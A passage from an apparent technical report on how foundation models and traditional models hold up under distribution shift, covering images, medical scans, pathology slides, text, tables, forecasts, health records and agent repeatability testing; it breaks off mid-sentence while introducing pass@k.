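Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated these explanations using the classifiers they had built to tell renditions from natural images. They trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images and another on a random sample of the same size from the same web dataset. They also removed stray photographs from the rendition tests and stray renditions from the photograph tests. The model trained only on natural images scored 17.8% on renditions, while the other scored 39.6%. On natural images, the first model scored slightly higher, 39.7% against 37.0%, so it was not simply a worse model. When the team replaced 13 million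 of its training images with renditions, its score on renditions rose to 40.8%.

More photographs would probably not have closed the gap. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, the models trained only on photographs were consistently about 40% as accurate as their counterparts on most rendition tests.

But a score of 17.8% is still far above chance when there are hundreds of classes. On the photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the natural-only models had about as much effective robustness as those trained on the unfiltered web data. So exposure to renditions explains much of CLIP's lead on renditions but not its lead on unusual photographs. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score.

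Kempf and colleagues studied the case between these two extremes, where a model has trained on several artistic styles but not on the one in the test. They trained CLIP models on photographs mixed with clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles and sketches, kept the training sets similar in size, and always tested on sketches of the same classes.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
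|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes on the answer list | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of classes not on the answer list | 36.9 |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes themselves | 44.3 |

The other styles supplied 10.6 of the 24.8 points between the first row and the last, so they improved accuracy on a style missing from the training set, though direct exposure to that style helped more. Accuracy dipped in the third row, where training on some sketches was worse than training on none. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned the shortcut of classifying every sketch as one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training. The fourth row supports this, since sketches of classes that were not possible answers did help. Accuracy on doodles, however, stayed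 poor even with the most diverse training set.

### Does broad coverage count as robustness?

Researchers mostly accept these measurements but disagree about what to call them. Some count broad coverage in the training data as robustness, because a shop that sorts customers' drawings, for example, gets a working model without collecting any drawings itself. Fang and colleagues take this view when they recommend designing better datasets to make models robust.

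The other camp reserves the word for cases unlike anything in training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the apparent generalisation of web-trained models an illusion and consider the old problem unsolved. They worry that a high score on sketches, from a model trained on millions of them, does little to predict how the model will perform on a kind of picture that nobody thought to include in its training data.

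*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about artificial corruptions. Blurred and noisy pictures were easy to find in a large web dataset, so ImageNet-C no longer tests a model trained on that dataset on anything new. The paper introduces six distortions that should be rare on the web. One rebuilds a picture out of small tiles that are other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The paper tests 58 vision models on 16 broad classes, such as dogs and boats, and compares them with 19 people who did the same task in a laboratory.

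The new distortions separated the models much better than the old tests. Among nine models pretrained on the same web data, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other shifted datasets. Many models did badly, but the best matched or beat the best human participants. The best models' results count against the view that web-trained models can handle only the kinds of images they were trained on.

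Li and colleagues' test isn't conclusive, because nobody can prove that a distortion is absent from a huge web dataset. Part of their evidence that the distortions are new is that models perform poorly on them, but a picture can be hard without being new. The participants also had only 2.5 seconds to look at each picture.

For someone choosing a model, the dispute matters most when the pretraining data did not cover the change they expect, such as a new type of satellite sensor. Experiments by Kempf and colleagues suggest that varied pretraining may still help in that case, but only a test on the new images will show how much.

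### Pretraining does not remove bias from the task data

So far, all the shifted images have looked different from the training images. A model can also fail on images that look familiar, because it relied on a spurious feature that no longer predicts the right answer. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps with failures on unfamiliar-looking images but not with failures caused by spurious features.

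Their reasoning starts from logistic regression. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier only on daytime photographs, so a feature measuring darkness is always zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the values of its feature, so the weight on darkness never changes. After training, that weight is still random if the model started from random weights, but it may hold useful information about night photographs if the model was pretrained. The weight has no effect on daytime photographs, where training leads to the same behaviour from any starting weights.

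Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a general version. Let W be the subspace that contains all the training inputs, and assume that the training loss has a minimum. With a suitable step size, gradient descent ends at

ŵ = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to W)

where w₀ is the vector of starting weights and w* depends only on the task data. Pretraining changes w₀, so it can affect only the second term, and the second term has no effect on inputs inside W. If the task data contains a bias, that bias is part of w*.

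Because deep networks differ from logistic regressions, the team also checked the idea on four altered versions of ImageNet. In two of them, the test pictures contained nothing new. One had a colour tint that went with the class in training but not in testing, and the other changed how often each class appeared. In the other two versions, the test pictures did contain something new. One had tints that never appeared in training, and the other had upside-down pictures. The team fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained model on each version and compared them with a network trained from scratch. The pretrained models had almost no effective robustness on the first two versions and a substantial amount on the other two.

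Existing test sets fit the pattern fairly well. Among 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 1.8 points, while some of them had large gains on sketches. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also divided the sketches and renditions by whether they could pass for ImageNet pictures, and found that pretraining helped more with those that could not.

This is consistent with the finding that CLIP resists spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers do, because the models in this study trained on the task data, while zero-shot CLIP does not. Zero-shot CLIP therefore can't learn the bias in that data, although it can still have biases from its own pretraining.

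If a model's bias comes from the task data, the remedy should be to change that data. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces in which 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A network that learns to recognise blond hair from it tends to use gender as a cue and does badly on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave little more robustness than training from scratch. Fine-tuning the same CLIP model on just 64 pictures gave high accuracy and much greater robustness. Half of these pictures were originals and half were edited copies in which only the hair colour had changed, so every other feature was equally common among blond and non-blond people.

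All 64 pictures showed women, yet the model also worked on men. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs became robust too, but they needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy. So the careful selection of pictures removed the bias, while pretraining let the model generalize beyond the few examples. Balancing the number of pictures in each group worked less well than editing, which is a problem because not every task allows such neat edits. Changing someone's hair in a photograph is easy, but producing a convincing copy of an X-ray in which only the disease has changed is much harder.

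The two remedies also work together. On satellite images, where a model had to handle later years and perform well in every region, the team combined pretraining with a method that retrains only the last layer on data balanced by region. The two helped on mostly different images, and combining them gave the highest effective robustness.

### Chest X-rays from adults to children

Medical images often have both problems, because images of a new group of patients may look different and the training data may be biased. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, tested six foundation models and two older convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. They adapted each model on about 12,000 X-rays of adults, then tested it on X-rays of other adults and of children. The models had to recognise five labels, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and "no finding".

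As with the loans, the scores below measure how well a model ranks cases. They are percentages averaged over the labels, and random guessing would score 50. Each cell lists the score for adults first, then the score for children.

| Model | Pretraining data | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Labelled photographs | 77.6 → 56.1 | 88.4 → 66.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Labelled photographs | 74.4 → 46.8 | 75.4 → 50.8 |
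| CLIP | Captioned general images | 73.2 → 53.0 | 81.7 → 68.5 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 83.4 → 57.2 | 84.7 → 71.1 |
| BiomedCLIP | Captioned biomedical images | 85.4 → 75.0 | 86.0 → 71.8 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 92.0 → 79.3 | 92.4 → 76.5 |
| BioViL-T | Medical images and text | 80.7 → 39.2 | 87.9 → 68.2 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 92.3 → 79.2 | 93.2 → 78.8 |

Every model lost more than 10 points on the children's images. The best foundation models did much better than the older networks, but being a foundation model did not guarantee this. With a linear probe, CLIP and DINOv2 did about as badly as DenseNet-121, and BioViL-T did worse than chance. RAD-DINO had the strongest and steadiest results, although its pretraining was the narrowest of the six. It has the same design and size as DINOv2 but was trained on chest X-rays, which suggests that relevant pretraining mattered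 more here than broad pretraining. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove this.

Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the foundation models and the older networks. All six foundation models then beat DenseNet-121 on images of children, but CLIP and BioViL-T did so by only about 2 points. Those two leads mean little, because DenseNet-121's score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. The older networks may also have been at a disadvantage because they were much smaller than most of the foundation models and all the convolutional networks used one set of learning rates. Those settings may not have suited EfficientNet-B0, which reached only 75% on images of adults even after full fine-tuning.

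A model that ranks cases well can also diagnose them poorly. When the researchers used a fixed cut-off to turn scores into diagnoses, RAD-DINO with a linear probe had an F1 score of 56.5 for adults and 24.0 for children. The F1 score reflects both missed findings and false alarms. Part of the drop is probably because some findings were rare among the children. Even so, a hospital that extends such a model to children should check its cut-offs as well as its ranking.

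Age may not explain the whole drop. The adult and child X-rays came from different datasets and were labelled differently. A disease counted as present in an adult training image if any one of three radiologists reported it, whereas a single radiologist labelled each child's image. To isolate the effect of age, researchers would need X-rays of adults and children from the same hospitals, labelled in the same way.

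### Which hospital did the slide come from?

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Each hospital prepares, stains and scans its slides a little differently, and the differences show in the digital image. If one hospital contributed most of the examples of a certain cancer, a model could use that hospital's staining as a spurious feature and misread slides from elsewhere.

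Pathology foundation models learn from large, varied collections of unlabelled slides, but this has not yet made them ignore such details. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) looked at the 50 images that each model represented as most similar to a given image, and compared how many showed the same type of cancer with how many came from the same medical centre. Only Virchow2, of the ten models tested, gave more weight to the cancer than to the centre.

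*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that for all but one of the ten models in this work, a classifier could tell from the model's features which centre an image came from, with 93% to 99% accuracy. Images from the same centre but with a different diagnosis tended to cause the diagnostic errors. The paper also describes a later study by Kömen and colleagues, in which none of the 20 models tested was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.69. Standardising the colours of the slides and correcting the models' features did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres, even when combined.

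*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) notes that newer versions of these models still carry hospital signatures that can bias their results. But models differ a lot. On skin cancer slides, *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) found that one model, PLIP, grouped samples strongly by hospital, while another, KEEP, did so much less. Robustness rankings also seem fairly stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models on three benchmarks and got similar orders each time, with a correlation of about 0.90. A laboratory can therefore learn something useful from published rankings before running its own test. One public benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying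 pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) still found pathology foundation models consistently more robust than older networks. It compared twelve of them with ResNets in two tests, one that applied eleven realistic alterations to the images and one that split the data so that test images were unlike the training images. The foundation models were more robust on both, and medium-sized ones did as well as the largest or better. The alterations are weaker evidence than the split, because a model can withstand simulated changes and still fail on images from a real scanner, as DinoBloom did with blood cells.

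Many published evaluations take all their slides from one institution, so they can't reveal a hospital effect. A laboratory choosing a model should keep every slide from at least one hospital out of training and test on those. It should also check how each diagnosis is spread across the training hospitals. If nearly all the examples of one cancer come from a single hospital, the model can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the cancer, and the work of Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggests that a larger pretrained model won't fix this. Adding slides of that cancer from other hospitals, and slides of other cancers from that hospital, is more likely to help.

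## Testing on text, tables, forecasts and health records

Shifts in text, tables, time series and health records are harder to see than the difference between a photograph and a sketch, so testers usually create them by splitting a dataset by the source, region, social group or year of each example. They train the traditional model on one part and test it on the other. They may also train the foundation model on the first part, give it that part as context, or test it without that part.

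### Text from a new source

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared early language models such as BERT with older classifiers. In one test, they used two sets of film reviews, long ones by ordinary viewers (IMDb) and short ones by experts (SST-2). They trained each model on one set and tested it on both.

The traditional models included a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order, and two kinds of neural network that use word order, LSTMs and ConvNets. The networks started from word vectors that other researchers had trained on huge text collections, so they also had a little pretraining. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on the training source and then on the other source.

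| Model | Trained on viewers' reviews | Trained on experts' reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9 → 78.3 | 80.6 → 73.9 |
| LSTM | 91.3 → 79.9 | 87.4 → 82.1 |
| ConvNet | 91.0 → 80.0 to 83.0 | 85.3 → 81.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 → 87.6 | 91.9 → 87.5 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 → 91.0 | 95.6 → 92.8 |

The ConvNet's two scores on experts' reviews, 80.0 and 83.0, come from two sets of word vectors.

After training on viewers' reviews, the LSTM and BERT Base differed in accuracy by half a point on that source but by almost 8 points on experts' reviews. Higher accuracy on the training source can't explain a gap that large. When trained on experts' reviews and tested on viewers' reviews, BERT Base lost 4.4 points and the ConvNet lost about as many, so most of BERT's lead over the ConvNet on viewers' reviews was already present on experts' reviews.

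Some train-test splits barely test robustness. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on reviews of American restaurants and tested them on reviews of Japanese ones, even the LSTMs' performance barely dropped. In a harder test, models scored how similar two sentences were. They were trained on headlines and tested on paraphrases from news stories. RoBERTa's correlation with human scores fell from 0.91 to 0.76, and one LSTM's fell from 0.66 to about zero.

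Larger versions of BERT were no more robust than smaller ones. RoBERTa, which was trained on more data, held up better than the large BERT. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because one set of the older word vectors was trained on about 840 billion words and word pieces, while BERT was trained on roughly 3 billion. Pretrained models also weren't more robust to every kind of change. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found the pretrained ones less robust than traditional ones when some of the data was noisy.

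### Prompted models against small fine-tuned ones

Small fine-tuned encoders like BERT have since become the standard choice for classifying text and are now the main alternative to large language models. This report counts them as foundation models too. Since both are pretrained, most recent comparisons show whether a buyer still needs labelled examples and a model trained on them, not whether pretraining helps.

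*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, used two datasets released in 2022 to avoid text that ChatGPT might have trained on. One contained product reviews, and the other contained medical cases with 50 possible diagnoses. On the reviews, ChatGPT and DeBERTa-L, an encoder with only 435 million parameters, both had an F1 score of 60.6. On the diagnoses, ChatGPT scored 20.2 and DeBERTa-L scored 4.5, while random guessing would score 4.

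This was weak evidence of robustness. The tests had only 331 reviews and 100 medical cases, and nobody had trained DeBERTa-L on reviews or diagnoses from any source. Without a score on familiar data, the results can't show how much either model's performance drops when the data changes.

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison with current models in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*. The task was to label social-media posts in five languages as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, on each dataset in turn, then tested them on that dataset and on the others. They gave the large language models only instructions. The table shows average scores on the same eight test sets. Each score is F1 averaged over the four emotions and multiplied by 100.

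| Model | Fine-tuned on the target dataset | Fine-tuned on another dataset | No training on these datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| tabularisai | 69.4 | 53.6 | 50.2 |
| XLM-EMO | 69.0 | 59.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | – | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | – | – | 53.3 |

GPT-6 Luna, a large OpenAI model used zero-shot, came within about a point of encoders trained on the target dataset and clearly beat encoders trained on other datasets. The much smaller Qwen3.5-2B, also used zero-shot, did no better than the encoders trained on other datasets, so zero-shot use alone doesn't explain GPT-6 Luna's result. XLM-EMO did worse after fine-tuning on a dataset other than the target than it did in its published form. A company without its own labels may therefore lose accuracy by training on someone else's.

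Results varied widely by dataset. The best zero-shot systems beat the fine-tuned encoders by 13 to 16 points on German Reddit posts but lost by 17 to 22 on GoEmotions, the largest dataset. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that on a new dataset, one of these systems could score anywhere from 22 points worse to 20 points better than a fine-tuned tabularisai. Fine-tuning seemed to help more with more training data, but ten test sets are too few to establish that. The datasets are also public, so the language models may have been trained on some of the posts.

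The type of label seems to matter too. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) kept most of their test sets off the public web. The stronger prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder at judging the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, but the encoders beat most of the prompted models at identifying topics and genres, which annotators had labelled using detailed guidelines. People broadly agree on what makes a speech negative, but a model needs examples to learn how one organisation separates 22 policy topics.

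Encoders trained for a task can outperform a prompted large language model on familiar data but do worse than it on data from a new source. In *Bridging the Domain Divide*, Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026) asked models to label each line of a doctor's note with the section it belongs to. They trained encoders on general hospital notes, then tested them on general notes and on 100 obstetric notes. One of the best encoders had an F1 score of 0.78 on the general notes and 0.66 on the obstetric notes, with each section weighted by how often it occurs. Llama 3.3 70B, prompted with instructions and a short formatting example, rose from 0.64 on the general notes to 0.86 on the obstetric notes.

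Llama's improvement on the obstetric notes suggests that they were an easier test for it, partly because it had about 30 headings to choose from instead of 51. The size of its lead is therefore uncertain. It also invented headings on 3.5% of the lines in the general notes, but almost never in the obstetric notes.

Large models may keep an advantage on data from new sources even when small models are also trained for the task. *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that small encoders could detect hate speech well on the dataset they were trained on, but were consistently less robust on other datasets than fine-tuned large language models. On familiar data, a large model may be only slightly better. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), an encoder with 110 million parameters came within 1.5 points of Claude Sonnet 5 at detecting anxiety in social-media posts.

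### Text from a later year

Zero-shot models have no task-specific training data to go out of date, but they can still do badly on later text. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, Ovcharov (2026) split Ukrainian court decisions into three periods: before the war, after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and after the full-scale invasion of 2022. Two zero-shot models and a traditional model, a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs, predicted the outcome of each case. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

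| Model | Tested on 2008–13 | Tested on 2014–21 | Tested on 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression trained on 2008–13 | 86.5 | 76.3 | 58.6 |
| Regression trained on 2014–21 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 64.5 |
| Regression trained on 2022–26 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Nemotron Super 3, zero-shot | 90.5 | 82.7 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3 235B, zero-shot | 88.1 | 86.3 | 66.1 |

The oldest regression scored 27.9 points lower on the newest cases than on cases from its own period. A regression trained on the newest cases reached only 69.3% on them, so 17.2 points of the drop reflect harder cases. The other 10.7 points come from using an outdated model, and retraining would recover them.

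The zero-shot models' scores fell by 29 and 22 points. Ovcharov tested them on a smaller set with equal numbers of each outcome, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the regression's. Still, broad pretraining didn't prevent a large fall. Adding solved examples to the prompt doesn't reliably help either. On a related test of case outcomes, doing so lowered Qwen3 235B's accuracy by 26 points.

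*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) makes the same separation between harder text and outdated training for language models in general. If L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model pretrained on year s, the cost of the mismatch is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Across three text collections, this drop in performance grew steadily with the gap between the training and test years. It was also larger when models were tested on text from after their training year than on text from before it. Ovcharov's regressions show the same asymmetry, perhaps because courts still apply old statutes alongside new ones. Tests on old documents will therefore tend to overstate how well a model will work on future ones.

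### How a tabular foundation model makes predictions

A tabular foundation model uses labelled rows much as a language model uses solved examples in a prompt. To pretrain one such as TabPFN, developers write a program that invents random rules linking columns to labels and generates a table from each rule. They hide the labels of some rows, have the network predict them from the remaining rows, and adjust its parameters to reduce the error. After millions of tables, the network approximates

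p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Here D is the set of labelled rows, x is a new row, y is its label and φ is a possible rule. The formula averages the predictions of all the possible rules, giving more weight to those that fit the labelled rows well. For the lender, D would be past loans and x would be a new applicant.

The formula also assumes that the new row follows the same rule as the labelled rows, so pretraining may not protect against a concept shift.

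### Tabular models under shift

In July 2026, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine models on three datasets with ready-made splits (*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*).

| Dataset | What the model predicts | What differs in the shifted test | Labelled rows for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Whether a borrower repays a home-equity credit line | Share of borrowers who repay | 2,220 |
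| Childhood Lead | Whether a child has high blood lead | Household poverty level | 11,807 |
| Voting | Whether a person votes | Southern US states instead of other regions | 37,548 |

The researchers measured how well each model ranked cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The typical drop in score under shift ranged from 0.003 on Voting to 0.060 on Childhood Lead. Models that ranked familiar cases better usually ranked shifted cases better too. The TabPFN versions had the highest scores overall, but their drops were no smaller than other models'. Loza and colleagues conclude that tabular foundation models are not inherently robust to shift.

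That conclusion seems reasonable, but some details are questionable. The familiar HELOC test has only 278 borrowers, so a score of about 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, as large as many of the losses. A pure label shift leaves ranking unchanged, so any real loss on HELOC must have another cause. The paper also groups Google's TabFM with models pretrained on real tables but describes TabFM's pretraining tables as synthetic, which weakens the paper's comparison of real and synthetic pretraining.

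The study's biggest gap is that it includes no boosted trees, so the lender can't use it to decide whether to replace them. *StreamTab* (2026) directly compares TabPFN with LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program, on data that changes over time. The task is to predict which members of a network will connect next, such as which users will message each other. Both models received the same features and the same recent labelled rows. The researchers refitted the trees whenever those rows changed but left TabPFN's parameters unchanged.

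TabPFN won most of the comparisons, though often narrowly, with a median lead of 0.13 to 2.28 points depending on how the researchers chose the false connections that the models had to reject. LightGBM won four, by up to 3.89 points. Because both models kept receiving new rows, the results show which one uses recent data better, but not which would perform well for longer without it.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, on 49 datasets. TabPFN led by 0.026 on the original tables. Under eight artificial changes, such as adding noise columns or distorting the numbers, its lead ranged from 0.014 to 0.046, and in five of the eight it stayed within 0.006 of the original lead. So TabPFN's advantage on the altered tables mostly reflects its higher accuracy on the original ones.

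A dataset can be too large for a model, which rules the model out however accurate it is. Mitra, one of the nine models in the July study, accepts at most 10,000 training rows. Loza and colleagues could not run another, LimiX, on the full Voting data even with a 47-gigabyte graphics card. These limits may not last, since developers release new versions quickly. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) already cites a report on TabPFN-3.5, which is newer than any version in the July study.

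### Forecasts

A forecaster can split a series only by time, because a random split would let the model learn from the future. The usual method is rolling-origin backtesting, in which the tester gives the model data up to one date, scores its forecast for the following weeks, then moves the date forward and repeats. The serious baselines for comparison are old statistical methods that need little computing power. Exponential smoothing gives recent values more weight, ARIMA models predict from past values and past errors, and the Theta method combines a long-run trend with short-run movements. Simple averages of these methods are also strong baselines.

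Time-series foundation models learn from many series and then forecast a new one without training on it. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) argues that these models have changed how organisations produce forecasts but have not yet been shown to make forecasts more accurate in general. He draws on a 2024 article by Christoph Bergmeir, who found that papers on these models often implemented statistical methods poorly, chose them selectively or left them out. Some papers compared a foundation model with a single classical method when the established benchmark was a combination of several.

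Leaked test data is the other problem. Hyndman cites a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used across 22 of these models. Only 6%, about 24, had never appeared in any model's training data. Leakage can also be indirect. A model that trained on one shop's sales through the pandemic has information about how the pandemic affected other shops, even if it never trained on their sales. A company that backtests on its own private data should therefore use a test period that starts after the model's pretraining data ends.

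Public rankings can mislead even without leakage, because they average over many unrelated series. A common measure is

MASE = average forecast error / average error of a naive forecast on the training data

where both errors ignore sign and the naive forecast simply repeats the last value. A model could have the best average MASE over hundreds of series and still do badly on hospital admissions. Hyndman adds that rankings rarely report running costs, speed or how models cope with sudden breaks in a series.

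These criticisms weaken the evidence for foundation models but do not show that the models are less accurate. The strongest argument for them is that a retailer with 50,000 products can use one pretrained model instead of building and maintaining a separate one for each, which helps most if it employs no statisticians. Pretraining may also help with new products, since six weeks of sales give an ARIMA model little to learn from. A retailer can check both points by backtesting the foundation model against an average of well-implemented statistical methods and reporting new products separately.

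### Health records

A hospital's patients, treatments and record-keeping change over time, so the natural way to split health records into training and test data is by year. The standard baseline is a logistic regression or boosted trees model that uses counts of the diagnoses, drugs and tests in a patient's record. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared count-based models with a foundation model at Stanford's hospitals.

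Guo and colleagues' model treats a patient's history as a sequence of medical codes and learns to predict the next day's codes. They then froze the model and used its summary of each patient as the input to a logistic regression, which they compared with a regression that used features based on counts. They trained both regressions on patients admitted from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2021. The table shows the loss in ranking performance for the three tasks where they report it.

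| Prediction | Test years | Loss with counts | Loss with the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more | Average over later years | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 4.4% | 7.3% |

The pretrained model also ranked patients better in every period on all tasks except readmission. Results were similar when the researchers replaced both regressions with boosted trees, so the advantage didn't depend on a weak final classifier. But the pretrained model's predicted probabilities were sometimes less accurate than the other model's, which matters to a hospital that acts when a patient's risk passes a fixed threshold.

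In a second experiment, the researchers pretrained the model on records from up to 1.8 million patients, and more data generally improved ranking. The larger sets also included more recent years, up to 2019, so some of the improvement may have come from using data closer in time to the test patients, who came from 2020 and 2021. All the patients came from one health system, so the study can't show how the model would do at another hospital.

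Later foundation models have not always beaten conventional clinical predictors. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with boosted trees on medical tables, with no deliberate shift between training and test data. XGBoost beat TabPFN-3 on two intensive-care datasets, scoring 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU. TabPFN-3 led on the diabetes and heart-disease tables, but by less than the scores varied between runs. A newer model may therefore not beat a hospital's existing trees, even on patients like those in the training data.

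Engineers can also use a general language model by writing out a patient's record as text, having the model turn it into a list of numbers, and training a small classifier on them. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* compares this approach with a newer version of the Stanford model, pretrained on 2.57 million records, and with counts, which it describes as a strong baseline. It also combines the outputs of the language model and the Stanford model to check whether each captures something the other misses. A hospital could repeat this comparison with the year split that Guo and colleagues used, since a good score on one period wouldn't show that the advantage lasts.

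### Which tasks favour which model

A good way to start choosing a model is to count the labelled examples from the place where it will be used. If there are thousands and the list of possible answers is fixed, a small model trained on them is hard to outperform, especially if the answers follow an organisation's own rules. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) recommends fine-tuned encoders for this work. In its tests they were at least as accurate as prompted language models and cost a tenth to a hundredth as much to run, a noticeable saving for a company that sorts millions of messages a day.

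A strong prompted model makes more sense when there are no local labels, when texts come from many sources, or when the categories keep changing. It's a better default than a classifier trained on another company's data. The buyer should still label a few hundred local examples for testing, because the results on emotions varied so much from one dataset to the next.

A foundation model is most worth trying on tables that are small enough to fit in the model's input and regularly get new labels. Boosted trees are still safer for very large tables. In health records, pretraining helps most when a hospital has long patient histories but few examples of the outcome. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* notes that recent health-record models need fewer labelled examples to adapt to a task.

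If the main worry is change over time, fresh data may matter more than the type of model. To test this, the lender could refit its trees on the latest loans with known outcomes, give TabPFN the same loans as context, and score both on later loans. If refitting the trees brings most of the improvement, the lender needs a schedule for updating its model more than a new kind of model.

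## Testing whether the model gets the same task right every time

Most of the tests so far score each case once. That is usually enough for a traditional classifier, because a second run on the same case gives the same answer. A language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a buyer also needs to know what share of tasks it solves on every attempt.

### Why the answers vary

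The lender's boosted trees give exactly the same score when a case is rerun, because each tree compares the same numbers with the same thresholds. An analyst can therefore reproduce a wrong score and look for its cause.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). At each step, the network gives every possible token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

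p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then picks a token at random using these probabilities. Lowering the temperature, T, shifts probability towards the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the top one, which ought to make the answer repeatable.

In practice, answers can still vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Rabanser and colleagues list this rounding among the causes of variation at temperature zero, along with the number of other requests a server is handling and how its chips schedule work. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one ranks first. The rest of the answer builds on that token, so two runs can produce very different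 answers. Agents can diverge even more, since a different search query returns different pages.

The variation comes from generating text, not from broad pretraining. In a linear probe on a frozen image encoder or a traditional neural network, rounding may change the last decimal places of a score, but it changes the answer only for cases almost exactly on the decision boundary. A hospital comparing two X-ray classifiers can therefore spend little time on repeatability, while a company that wants an agent to handle refunds should test the agent's repeatability early.

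### How to run the test

The tester first repeats each task several times with the same wording and settings, and resets any records the agent can change before each new attempt. Which of two methods scores higher can also depend on the run. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tests systems that diagnose software faults. With Luna, the weaker of the two models it compares, a system called Codex got 62%, 69% and 76% of cases right on three runs. A rival system got between 66% and 71%, so a single run of each could have put either one ahead.

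The next step is to reword the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. Someone should check that each paraphrase still has the same right answer, because one that drops a date, for example, is a different task. Each paraphrase also needs several runs, because an agent that fails a reworded task once might fail the original just as often. Traditional text models should get the same paraphrases, because a classifier that counts words may treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" differently.

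Then the tester changes details that shouldn't matter. In the Princeton University tests by Rabanser and colleagues, a flight database that normally gave a departure time as "14:00:00" gave "2:00 PM" instead, and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber". Finally, the tester makes some tools fail, for example by making them return a server error or only part of the data. A good agent tries again or tells the user what is missing, while a bad one may take the error to mean there are no results, or invent some.

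For each kind of change, the Princeton researchers divide accuracy under the change by ordinary accuracy and cap the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

It is worth checking how many of the faults actually reach the agent. The Princeton team's fault rate was 20%, but in its published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, before it passes an error on. The agent would then receive an error on only

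0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2% of its calls. If the experiments ran that way, they were a mild test of how agents handle broken tools.

### pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency

Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and that one attempt doesn't affect another. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

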